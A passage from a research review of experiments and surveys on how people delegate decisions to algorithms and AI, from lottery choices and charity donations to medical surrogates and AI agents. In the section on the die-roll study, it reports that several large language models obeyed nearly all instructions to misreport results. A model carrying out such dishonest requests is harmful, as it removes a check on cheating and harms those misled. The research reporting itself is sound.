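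Some participants had already answered all the problems and automatically got their earlier answer if they paid the 25 cents. They gave up the choice 31% of the time. Others were seeing the problems for the first time and had to pick an option if they paid, and they gave up the choice 55% of the time. A third group had answered before but had to pick again if they paid, and they gave it up 46% of the time. Reminding this group of their earlier answers made no significant difference. Many of them apparently preferred to let Pat decide rather than look at the options again and repeat their answer.

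Dykstra and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed what happened to people who gave up the choice:

| What people get if they give up the choice | Gave it up when their earlier answer would stand | Gave it up when facing the problem for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Pat's choice, unseen | 31% | 55% |
| An option picked at random | 21% | 36% |
| Pat's choice, shown to them | 60% | 68% |

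People were less willing to accept a random option than Pat's choice, so they weren't delegating thoughtlessly. They also gave up the choice less often when they knew that Pat made unusual choices. The high figures in the bottom row are easy to explain, at least for people who had answered before. Pat's choice matched their own about half the time, and in those cases they would have been paying 25 cents for an option they could get for free.

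These percentages don't show how many people dislike deciding, since anyone who let Pat choose also saved the fee. The differences between the columns are more informative, because the fee was the same in both. Another version of the experiment suggests that experience doesn't explain the whole difference. All its participants were new to the problems, but some had to say what they would choose even if they let Pat decide, so delegating saved them no thought. That group gave up the choice 43% of the time, compared with 52% for people who could avoid nearly all the thinking. An earlier version of the paper, *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?* (Dykstra, Exley and Niederle, 2022), attributed about two thirds of the original gap to avoiding a decision and a third to inexperience.

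Picking again took little effort, since participants who had to do it finished the whole study in about the same time as those whose earlier answers stood, roughly 17 minutes. If such a small burden raised delegation by 15 percentage points, how often people delegate depends a lot on how they are asked. Ruth will probably be more willing to let an assistant choose her pension fund if it offers before she has looked at the list than if it offers after she has picked a fund. The company that makes the assistant could therefore get more people to delegate without making it any better at choosing.

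People are also poor judges of who will want to delegate. When Dykstra and colleagues asked people to guess, the respondents expected women to give up the choice 11 or 12 percentage points more often than men, but the actual choices showed no consistent difference. An assistant designed around such expectations would take decisions away from women who wanted to make them.

### From lotteries to a marriage or a career

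These experiments show that some people will pay to choose even when choosing gets them nothing better, so Ruth could refuse to delegate without distrusting the system. Others will pay not to choose, so she could also be eager to delegate without thinking the system is wiser than she is. The experiments used lotteries worth a few pounds, but there is no reason to assume the same can't happen with a decision about a job in Aberdeen.

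The size of the premium is much harder to generalize, because the experiments provide little evidence about choices with stakes thousands of times higher. Even if Ruth would pay 5% of a lottery's value to choose it herself, she might not give up £2,000 of a £40,000 salary to choose her own job.

The two-step method would also be difficult to use on Ruth's decision, because it needs options that she values equally, and she is torn between Leeds and Aberdeen rather than indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year from the Aberdeen firm would decide it, just as a slightly larger prize decides a choice between two equally good lotteries. The extra £100 almost certainly wouldn't decide it for her, because she hasn't worked out how to weigh the money against her mother. Choosing for herself may help her do that, so the value of choosing is hard to separate from the value of the result.

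They are even harder to separate in a marriage. The algebra above treats the pleasure of choosing as a fixed bonus on top of the prize, which is reasonable for a lottery because it pays the same whoever picks it. Freundt and colleagues recognise that choosing might instead change what the result is worth. This is probably true of Ruth's marriage, since part of its value comes from her having chosen it. The amount people will pay to pick their own lotteries can't measure that part.

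The effort a decision takes could make people more or less willing to delegate it. Deciding whom to marry takes much more thought than picking a lottery, and if people delegate to avoid a few seconds of thought, they might be very tempted to delegate a decision they would worry about for a month. But many people enjoy thinking about their own future and find lotteries dull. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect people to value choosing more when it is enjoyable and when they want to be responsible for the result, and less when it is unpleasant or they don't want that responsibility. A decision about marriage can fit both descriptions within a short time.

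*A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (Freundt and Herz, 2025) measured the preference for choosing in the general population of nine countries. The preference was widespread, but its strength differed starkly between countries. Within each country, it was stronger among people who valued self-reliance. An average from one country is therefore a poor guide to how people elsewhere feel about choosing a lottery, let alone about making a major decision such as whom to marry.

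Finally, a price shows what someone wants once she can delegate, but she may have been better off without that option. Freundt and colleagues point out that a participant who pays to keep a choice might have been happier if someone had given her one of the lotteries and never asked whether she wanted to choose. Ruth might likewise turn down the system's offer to decide about Aberdeen, then spend the rest of the week wondering what it would have decided.

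## Experiments with human and machine deciders, and who takes the blame

The Londoners who paid a control premium to keep their choices from an algorithm did not have the option of a human adviser. Other researchers have offered people a choice between a person and a machine and recorded which one they picked. A few have also asked how responsible people felt after handing over a decision, and their results suggest a motive for delegating that has little to do with who decides better.

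### Aversion, appreciation and unfair comparisons

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term algorithm aversion for preferring a human judge, or oneself, to an algorithm that performs at least as well. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some bad ones, became less willing to rely on it, even when it had clearly beaten the human forecaster. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. People who had to estimate things like a stranger's weight from a photograph relied more on advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

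People's aversion to machine deciders seemed firmer for moral decisions. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2018 that people objected to machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, war and driving, even when the decisions turned out well. Participants doubted that a machine could fully think or feel, and thought a moral decision required both.

Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, argue that experiments like these never showed a general dislike of machines. In many of them, participants learned a lot about the human and little about the algorithm, or the reverse. In AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023), Schaap gives the example of a choice between a doctor with human empathy and a robot that is good at calculations. Many people pick the doctor, although diagnosis depends mainly on the calculations.

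Antoniou, a researcher at the University of Cyprus, writes that since algorithms and language models came into wide use, people have often been negative about taking their advice, delegating to them or accepting their results. But Schaap and Bosse cite research in which people's stated preference for human advice didn't predict whether they used it.

### Who should divide the money

*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) asked people who should divide up a few euros, but Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* said the study suggested the answer was yes.

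Chugunova and Luhan recruited 212 people, nearly all of them students, and picked a few at random to act as deciders. The others earned tokens from a coin toss, counting zeros and a puzzle in an intelligence test, which stood for luck, effort and talent. They were then put in pairs, and a third party decided whether to move tokens from one member of the pair to the other. Each participant could ask for a human or an algorithm to do this. The human was a stranger who was paid a flat fee and told to be fair. The algorithm relied on a survey in which several hundred people had said what a fair division would be.

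Participants asked for the algorithm about 64% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to want it mainly when a human might be biased. To test this, they told some pairs and their potential decider which of two paintings each person preferred, since even a trivial shared taste can lead people to favour their own group. Participants who knew these preferences were less satisfied with the decisions, but they asked for the algorithm just as often.

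Each participant went through this with six different partners, then saw all the results and rated them on a seven-point scale. After accounting for how each decision affected their tokens, participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher, both for fairness and how happy they were with them. The Live Science headline overstated this difference by using the words "much happier". Getting the decider they had asked for made no difference to their ratings.

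Consistency made a bigger difference. Participants accepted decisions that rewarded effort but not luck, and decisions that gave everyone the same, even if they would have chosen another principle themselves. If a decision followed no recognisable principle, participants rated it about 1.4 points less fair, whether a human or the algorithm had made it. The algorithm made 13% of its decisions this way, compared with 3% for the humans.

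The algorithm was inconsistent because of how it used the survey. When one person had 100 tokens for effort and the other had none, 76% of the people surveyed left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76%. It drew a separate decision for each kind of token, as if one randomly chosen person had been asked about luck, another about effort and a third about talent.

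Participants knew only that the algorithm would apply the patterns in the survey, so they may have preferred the opinion of several hundred people to the opinion of one, rather than a machine to a human. Chugunova and Luhan doubt this, because people's attitudes to risk didn't predict which decider they asked for. But someone can like taking risks and still not want a single stranger to decide what is fair. The journal Public Choice (2025) printed a correction alongside the article, so anyone who needs the exact figures will need to read both.

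The participants also weren't delegating, since they couldn't have divided the money themselves. The experiment is better evidence about whom Ruth would want to divide a bonus between her and a colleague than about whether she would let a machine decide if she goes to Aberdeen.

### Better results or the final say

Schaap and Bosse ran three experiments, with about 210 people each, on how people trade a better result against keeping control. Every participant read about a human expert and an algorithm. Each of the two offered either a good result or a poorer one, and would either make a recommendation that the participant could reject or go ahead without the participant's approval. Participants then rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

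The first experiment asked participants to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income, with an expected profit of 3% or 21%. The second gave them a real pound to invest. The third asked them to imagine a dating service that matched people with 75% or 95% accuracy. The table shows how the average score changed with what the algorithm offered.

| Experiment | Poorer result → better result | No final say → final say |
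|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.6 → 5.0 | 3.5 → 4.0 |
| Investment of a real pound | 3.1 → 5.1 | No significant change |
| Imagined date | 2.9 → 4.2 | 2.7 → 4.4 |

What the human expert offered mattered in much the same way. In the two investment experiments, the overall average was close to 4, so participants had no general preference. In the dating experiment it was 3.5, a slight preference for the human.

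Schaap and Bosse conclude that how much people value control depends on the kind of decision. The profits they offered differed by a factor of seven and the accuracy of the matches by much less, which could explain why the result mattered less in dating. It wouldn't explain why having the final say mattered over three times as much in dating as in the imagined investment. People apparently mind a stranger choosing their date more than a stranger choosing their shares. Most of the philosophers discussed earlier made the same distinction between Ruth's pension and her marriage.

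The experiment with a real pound is harder to interpret. Schaap and Bosse infer that control isn't important when real money is at stake. But the pound was a gift, and participants could lose nothing more. In the first scenario, they imagined letting an expert or algorithm take money from their bank accounts every month. Control may have stopped mattering because the stakes were so low.

Keeping the final say can also cost people money. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) reports a ten-week investment experiment in which some people got recommendations from a robo-adviser, a program that gives financial advice, and others had one that carried out its recommendations by default. The default did significantly better than advice alone. Neither version led more people to enter the market, but both groups were more likely to stay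 in it than people who invested on their own.

An algorithm's objective also affects its appeal. In the lottery study by Suraci and colleagues, an algorithm that maximised average winnings was more popular than one that imitated people's own preferences. Participants mostly stuck with their first decision about whether to delegate. If they won nothing in a round, they became more likely to abandon the imitating algorithm, but not the other one. Suraci and colleagues could rule out dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices as the main reason for the difference in popularity.

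One possible explanation is that people can excuse a loss more easily with one algorithm than with the other. If the algorithm chose the bet with the best average payoff, someone who loses can tell herself that it was the right bet and she was unlucky. If it only predicted what she would have chosen, the loss looks more like her own mistake.

In *Algorithm Aversion as an obstacle in the establishment of robo advisors*, however, Filiz, Judek and colleagues offered participants a robo-adviser that always made the decision with the highest expected payment. Participants could see how good it was, but let it decide in only about 40% of cases.

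### One child or seven

*Robo-advisers are easy to blame*, by Klement, a former wealth manager, describes an experiment by Holzmeister and colleagues in which people could let a human or an algorithm manage their investments. Those who tended to blame others for failures were more likely to delegate. People were also more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human, though Klement could only speculate about why.

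*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) provides better evidence of a link between delegation and responsibility. Hüholt and Szech, economists at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gave people a choice between two charities. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation for a net to protect one child. Participants had 20 seconds to step in and have $7 go to Helen Keller International instead, for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The economists actually made the donation for about one participant in ten.

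Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant, whose own choice would then count for both of them. Anyone who delegated would never find out which charity got the money. In the first experiment, with 800 people, mainly students, 17% of those offered the AI delegated, compared with about 7% of those offered a person. In a second experiment, with more than 4,800 Germans and Americans chosen to resemble their countries' populations, the figures were 28% and 18%.

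Most people kept the decision in every version, so these results don't show a general wish to have machines settle moral questions. They do show that the aversion Bigman and Gray found by asking whether machines should make moral decisions can reverse when someone has 20 seconds to make a decision herself or hand it over.

Hüholt and Szech suspected that people wanted to shift responsibility. If so, people should use AI more when their decision affects whether a real child gets help. To test this, they told half the participants in the second experiment that the decision was hypothetical. The share who delegated to the AI rose from 25.9% when the decision was hypothetical to 29.7% when it was real. The share who delegated to a person fell from 20.7% to 15.9%.

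Participants also rated how well an AI could make moral decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. When they could delegate to a person, the average rating was 2.47 whether the decision was real or hypothetical. When they could delegate to the AI, it was 2.63 for hypothetical decisions and 2.81 for real ones. The AI was the same in every case, and participants knew almost nothing about it. Hüholt and Szech infer that people talked themselves into a better opinion of the AI because they wanted a good reason to use it.

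They compare this to moral wiggle room, uncertainty that lets people act selfishly and still think well of themselves. The term comes from a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang. Most participants chose $5 each for themselves and a stranger over $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger. But when they could avoid finding out what the stranger would get, many chose not to look and took the $6. In the Karlsruhe experiment nobody could earn anything by delegating, so the wiggle room only spared people an uncomfortable choice.

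The ratings rose by less than a fifth of a point when the decision was real, and the increase in delegators would explain only about 0.03 points of that. Delegators rated the AI about 0.73 points higher than other participants, but their share rose by only 3.8 percentage points. A less cynical explanation, which the experiment can't rule out, is that people offered a real choice thought harder about what an AI could do and were sincerely more impressed. If so, it is odd that the ratings rose for the AI's ability to feel but not for its ability to plan, because there is much better evidence that AI can plan.

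The reasons people gave fit either explanation. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. People can't easily claim that a random stranger knows better which children to help, so those who delegated to one had little choice but to admit they didn't want to make the decision. Those who delegated to an AI could give the more respectable reason that it would decide better.

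What they said was probably wrong. Hüholt and Szech had trained the AI on the answers of participants who made the decision themselves, so it imitated the same sort of people. Most participants were even less willing to delegate to such people than to the AI.

In the second experiment, delegators reported feeling less responsible than people who kept the decision, and the difference was larger when they had delegated to the AI. People who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more willing to delegate, so this doesn't prove that delegating made them feel less responsible.

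### Letting a machine do the cheating

Neither choice in the Karlsruhe experiment was very wrong, because both charities save lives. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who could profit by lying. Each of their 597 participants saw the results of ten die rolls and was paid according to the numbers they reported, with one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. An honest person would earn about 35 cents on average, and someone who reported ten sixes would earn 60.

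Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned participants to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them. There were three ways to instruct the machine.

| What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls herself | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Picked a set of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

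Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's reluctance to see themselves as cheats. A participant who turns the dial to profit never has to say "report a six when you see a two", so she can get the money without quite telling a lie. She probably still expected the machine to cheat, though. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine would do after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were correct.

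Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because honesty fell from 95% to 75% even when participants wrote a rule for each number and so had to spell out any lie. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected that drop. The dial may also exaggerate the effect, because putting profit at one end encourages people to turn it that way. The results were similar when the ends read "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but that dial still has profit at one end.

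In a second experiment, 801 people did the same task, but those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half delegated, whichever way they had to instruct the machine. If people had delegated in order to cheat, the dial should have attracted the most. Most participants apparently weren't looking for an excuse to cheat, but many of those who delegated used one when they had it.

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a machine. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more from the machine than from the human. Human agents mostly refused to cheat fully, even though they would have earned more by complying, whereas GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to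 current ones. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting the die to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating more than general reminders about honesty did.

The researchers found a similar gap in a tax game, in which participants owed 35% of their declared earnings to the Red Cross. Here people did ask for slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they wanted machines to declare 83% of the income and human agents to declare 85%.

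A person who refuses to lie is a check on whoever gives the orders. If Ruth asks a colleague to exaggerate her sales figures, he may say no, and she may feel ashamed of having asked. Using a machine that obeys removes that check, even if Ruth is no more dishonest than before.

### Whether the person who delegates is still responsible

In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had come to him for advice during the war. The Germans had killed the student's brother in 1940, and the student wanted to join the Free French in England. But his mother lived with him and had nobody else. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

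Sartre thought that asking for advice couldn't relieve the student of the choice. The student could have gone to a priest, but some priests supported the Resistance and others collaborated, so by choosing a priest he would have chosen what sort of advice to get. He also knew roughly what Sartre would tell him.

Ruth could do much the same with an AI system. If she starts the conversation by complaining about Leeds, she can probably guess which city it will recommend. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. People preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Someone who knowingly chooses a dishonest agent can't blame it for the false reports.

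Sartre's argument is weaker if Ruth has no idea what the system will recommend, because then she has chosen to follow its answer but hasn't chosen Aberdeen. She is clearly responsible for delegating, but it is a separate question whether she is responsible for what happens next, and some philosophers think nobody may be.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004. His argument goes roughly as follows:

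1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users can predict or control.
3. The machine isn't the kind of thing that can be responsible.
4. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody who is responsible for it.

Robert Sparrow, who argued that a friendly AI would still be a master, applied similar reasoning to weapons in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He argued that if an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and it makes no sense to punish the aircraft. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

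The usual reply is that the first step is wrong, because people are also responsible for the risks they knowingly take. A man who lends his car to a drunk friend can't predict whether the friend will hit anyone, but he is still to blame for lending it. He can't defend himself by saying that drunk people are unpredictable, since that was the reason not to lend it. On this view, a person who delegates a decision is responsible for choosing to delegate it. Her responsibility depends on what she knew about the system, whether she could have checked or stopped it, and how much she was risking on other people's behalf.

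This reply works well for most of the cheating in the die experiments, because people who turn a dial to maximum profit can predict the result well enough that there is no gap. It also works for some businesses, such as landlords who used the rent-setting software that Köbis and colleagues mention. Its makers marketed it as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", and it led to unlawful price-fixing. A landlord who bought it may not have known how it calculated a rent, but he had a fair idea that it would push rents up.

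The reply doesn't close the gap completely. Suppose Ruth manages the budget of a small charity and lets a system with an excellent record choose which of two clinics to fund. She checks its reasoning and finds nothing wrong, but it has made a mistake that no human expert would have noticed. She owes the patients an explanation and should try to repair the damage, but it seems harsh to blame her. If the system's makers were just as careful, nobody may deserve blame. The same can happen without machines, as when a careful surgeon loses a patient through bad luck. The gap is more troubling when someone uses a machine in order to make responsibility hard to trace.

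Hüholt and Szech describe a study by Feier and colleagues in which people who delegated a task that went badly got less punishment if they had delegated it to a machine rather than a human. They also cite research by Dong and Bocian on joint decisions by people and AI, in which participants held the AI more responsible for their own wrongdoing than for someone else's. If the machine really took over the responsibility, it shouldn't matter whose wrongdoing it was.

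### When Ruth wants someone else to blame

Suppose Ruth lets the system decide whether she goes to Aberdeen because she dreads telling her mother that she chose to leave. If the system picks Aberdeen, she can say that it weighed everything up and chose it. Her motive affects what we can infer from her decision to delegate.

Handing a decision to an AI doesn't show that a person trusts its judgement more than her own. She may say she does, and even believe it, but the Karlsruhe ratings suggest that this belief can come from the wish to delegate. A company that asked its users how wise its assistant was would partly be measuring how much they wanted to avoid making their own decisions.

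We also can't infer that she doesn't care where she lives or what happens to her mother. In the larger Karlsruhe experiment, 41% of the people who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. People who didn't care about the children would probably have found the choice easy.

She may not want a machine to run her life, either. If she already wants to go and asks a system that she expects to agree, she is still following her own preferences and has handed over only the blame. If she can't decide and would accept either answer, she has given up the choice, but to get relief from it rather than because she thinks the system knows best. A coin would settle the matter equally well, though it would probably be a worse excuse to give her mother.

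Relief can be a good reason to delegate. A man who has to decide whether doctors should switch off his wife's ventilator might reasonably want them to decide instead, even if he understands the facts as well as they do, because he would have to live with having made the decision. As far as his own welfare is concerned, that relief counts in favour of delegating. But it depends on the doctors being willing to answer for the decision, which an AI system can't do in the same way. Someone who delegates to a machine may feel relieved for a while and then find that others still expect her to explain the decision.

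Many people don't seem to want this relief very often. After Köbis and colleagues' participants had tried reporting for themselves and delegating to humans and machines, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. The tasks were short and the stakes low, so the same may not hold for a decision that someone dreads.

One way to find out whether Ruth is avoiding blame is to hold her responsible even if she delegates. Hüholt and Szech suggest testing what happens when researchers trace each outcome back to the person who delegated. Ruth's mother could do something similar by telling her that she will regard the decision as Ruth's, whatever the system recommends. If Ruth then decides for herself, she probably wanted to avoid blame more than she wanted advice. If she still lets the system choose, she may think it would choose better, or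 she may just be tired of thinking about the decision.

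## What people say in surveys

The experiments used lotteries, dice and small donations because researchers can't reasonably ask volunteers to hand over a real decision about marriage. In a survey, researchers can ask about any decision because nobody has to act on the answer, but that also means people can answer without thinking very hard.

### Nine areas of life

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 Americans between April and July 2026. They believe theirs is the first survey to systematically compare what the same people would delegate to AI agents at work and in everyday life. Each respondent saw one task from each of nine areas. The main question began "If an AI system could do this task for you completely" and continued "how much of the task would you want it to do?" The five answers ran from "none", scored as 0, to "the entire amount", scored as 4.

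| Area | One of its five tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Finding and booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting messages and emails | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding or creating recipes | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Searching and applying for jobs | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Reviewing symptoms | 1.95 |
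| Creative work | Writing stories or articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 |

Across all nine areas, 16% of answers were "none", 18% "a little", 26% "a moderate amount", 26% "a lot" and 15% "the entire amount". For mental health, 32% wanted the AI to do nothing, while for communication, 25% wanted it to do everything. The average for personal finance was middling, but opinions were split, with 19% wanting no AI at all and 17% wanting to hand over the whole task.

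Most of the 45 tasks are chores. A few involve real choices, such as picking a restaurant or deciding whether a health problem calls for a change of routine, but none is as big as Ruth's. The closest is help with job applications, which doesn't include deciding whether to accept an offer. The high score for travel shows that people would let an AI book the flight, but not whether they would let it decide where they go. So the survey is better evidence of how much work people would hand over than of how many decisions they would.

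People also weren't willing to pay much. The median respondent would pay $15 to have an AI do a work task once and $5 for a travel task, although travel had the highest score. The price was zero in 29% of answers.

Wheeler and colleagues also estimated how each of people's other answers was related to wanting more automation, holding the rest constant. Trust in the AI had the strongest link. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. People also wanted more automation if they would let the AI lead a joint effort, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money. Neither worry about privacy nor how much the task affected the person's long-term well-being or identity made a clear difference.

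One question comes close to Mill's concern and to the spoiled crossword. Respondents rated how worried they would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could fully perform the task. Each extra point of worry went with 0.08 points less automation, so an extremely worried person would want about 0.3 points less than someone with no worry. The same comparison for trust gives a difference of 1.9 points. The effect of worry seems real but small, at least for tasks like these. It might be larger for choosing a career than for sorting receipts, which few people find fulfilling. The figure for trust may be too high, because people who already want to delegate can talk themselves into trusting the AI more, as the Karlsruhe participants may have done.

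### Whether people want "bounded autonomy"

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps authority over the important steps. Their main evidence comes from answers to an open question about how respondents would like the AI to perform the task. One researcher sorted 2,156 answers under eight labels, and an answer could have several. In 66.2% of answers, people asked the AI to help, suggest or explain. In 48.0%, they asked it to perform the task or produce the finished product, and 25.6% of all answers contained both requests. Only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a human.

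One of these respondents wanted the AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". This is what Wheeler and colleagues mean by bounded autonomy, but fewer than one in eleven answers were like it. Some 25.6% of answers asked the AI both to help and to do the task, about 41% asked only for help, and another 22% asked only for the AI to do the task. The people who asked only for help intend to do the task themselves, so they don't want a machine with limited autonomy. Those who asked for both are the most likely to support bounded autonomy, but a request like "analyse my spending and cancel whatever I don't use" could count as both without leaving anything for a human to approve.

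The 8.8% is surely too low, though. Respondents were describing how the AI should work and weren't asked who should have the final say, so some who wanted it would not have mentioned it. The true share could be anything from a small minority to a large majority. The figure also leaves out everyone who wanted no AI involvement, since they never saw the question.

The other evidence is mixed. On average, respondents thought a task would need somewhat more than "moderate" collaboration between them and the AI. But they were rating how much collaboration the task would need to succeed, which depends partly on what they think the AI can do. A respondent might say that an AI needs her help to book a flight because it doesn't know her passport number, and still be happy to leave the rest to the AI. The trust ratings are better evidence. People trusted a team of a human and an AI about as much as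 a human worker (3.43 and 3.41 out of 5), and an AI alone rather less (3.02). That suggests they want a person involved, though not necessarily themselves.

The coding better supports a more modest conclusion, that people want different things from an AI for different tasks. People asked for support in 92% of answers about coping with emotional distress, while in 77% of answers about scheduling appointments they asked the AI to go ahead and do it.

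### Asking about permission directly

Far more people say they want a veto when a survey offers them one. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports early findings from the sixth round of its Global Dialogues, which asked more than a thousand people in several parts of the world about AI agents. For high-stakes tasks such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics, around eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting, even if this makes them slower. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when the AI makes a mistake.

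Part of the gap between eight in ten and 8.8% comes from the higher stakes, since few people would insist on approving a packing list. But much of it probably comes from how the question was asked, because people readily agree to a safeguard they wouldn't have thought to mention. Slowness is also a mild drawback. It would be useful to know how many would still want the agent to ask if it asked forty times a day. The summary doesn't explain how the Project chose its participants, so the eight in ten is best treated as a rough figure.

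YouGov, a polling company, asked 1,126 American adult citizens on 26–29 June 2026 what they would let AI do without human review or oversight. Majorities said they definitely would not let it drive their family on the highway (57%) or represent them in a legal dispute (55%). The most popular tasks were negotiating the price of a major purchase and answering their calls and messages, but only 28% would definitely or probably allow each.

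Among people who use AI at least daily, 52% would let it negotiate for them, compared with 8% of people who never use it. The gap was almost as wide for letting AI choose which news they see each day, at 47% and 4%. Using AI may make people more willing to rely on it, or people who are already willing to rely on it may use it more, and a single poll can't show which. Either way, Wheeler and colleagues' results probably overstate the general public's willingness, since 54% of their respondents used chatbots or similar systems at least once a day.

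In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) collected about a thousand answers on 100 tasks, including breaking up with a romantic partner. People seldom chose full automation, and no task's average answer favoured it. But Lubars and Tan didn't ask people to assume that an AI could do the whole task, which would often have been hard to imagine in 2019. Willingness to let an AI decide has probably grown since then.

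### When the patient can't choose

In most of these surveys, people who refuse to delegate may simply want to choose for themselves. That reason doesn't apply in surveys about medical incapacity. If Ruth is unconscious after a car crash, she can't decide whether doctors should put her on a ventilator, so somebody or something else has to.

When a patient can't make a decision, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Surrogates guess correctly in only 54% to 68% of hypothetical cases, according to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022), while random guessing would be right half the time. Many surrogates also find making these decisions traumatic. In one study the paper cites, a third of those who decided for someone in intensive care developed symptoms associated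 with post-traumatic stress.

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that estimates what a patient would want based on what similar patients want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) described an earlier version of the idea, which already included the choice between using the estimates to inform the family and using them to replace it.

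Researchers put that choice to more than 1,100 patients at a hospital in Washington DC. They asked the patients to imagine a car accident, and explained that doctors could look up which treatments people of the same gender and similar age, education and cultural background would want. About 54% wanted the doctors to give this information to their family and let the family decide. Another 18% wanted the doctors to follow the prediction unless the family objected, and 7% wanted them to follow it even if the family objected. Only 15% didn't want anyone to use the prediction.

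These options resemble three of Ruth's arrangements (information, a revocable decision and a binding one), but with the family in her place. So 79% would accept some use of the program, but very few would let it make the final decision. None of the options left the choice to the respondents, so they can't have been trying to keep it for themselves. When the researchers suggested that the prediction might make the right treatment more likely, only 13% chose the more accurate method even if it left their family out.

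When people in the other surveys ask for human approval, they may partly want someone who knows them to be involved, whether that is themselves or someone else. They may also overrate how well that person knows them. Patients often say they want their family to decide because their family knows what they would want, but studies of surrogates suggest that families are often wrong about this.

Most patients who rejected the predictor and gave a reason said either that they were unique or that their family already knew their wishes. A few worried about stereotypes, including a gay Hispanic Catholic man on a low income who didn't expect to want what other men of that description wanted. Hardly anyone objected to involving a machine as such. But the case removes only the wish to make the choice when it comes. A patient who says in advance how others should decide for her still has some autonomy.

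Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 surrogates, people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult, and 21 supported the predictor if it would make their guesses more accurate. The other five wouldn't use it, because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Surrogates generally thought that they, rather than the patient's earlier preferences, should determine how to make the decision, including whether to consult the predictor. One woman, who had long made decisions for her husband, liked the idea because "It's not saying it's going to make a decision for you." She would have disagreed with her husband if he had asked for the prediction to be binding.

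A newer proposal would replace the lookup with a language model trained on the patient's own writing and records. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, describe a similar early prototype that reached up to 70.6% accuracy, about the same as surrogates or slightly better. Patients who rejected the lookup because they saw themselves as unique might accept a program tailored to them, or they might find it more intrusive. Earp and colleagues also discuss a suggestion that the program could draft a patient's instructions while she is well enough to correct them, so she would have the choice that the Washington question ruled out.

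### How wording moves the figures

At the start of the survey, the researchers asked the Washington patients whether the predictor sounded like a good or a bad idea, and only 55% said good. The 79% came from the last question, after the patients had read that the predictor might reduce the stress on their family and might help them get the treatment they wanted. They hadn't learned anything about how accurate it was. The last question also offered three ways to accept the predictor and only one way to reject it outright, and about one patient in six skipped the question.

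Surveys usually find that people trust AI less to make decisions than to provide information. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 poll, 48% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in AI to provide accurate information, 35% to make unbiased decisions, and 23% to make ethical ones. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* found a much larger drop among 21 members of hospital patients' councils. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement averaged 4.29 that AI has a role in healthcare, but 1.38 that it should make treatment decisions on its own.

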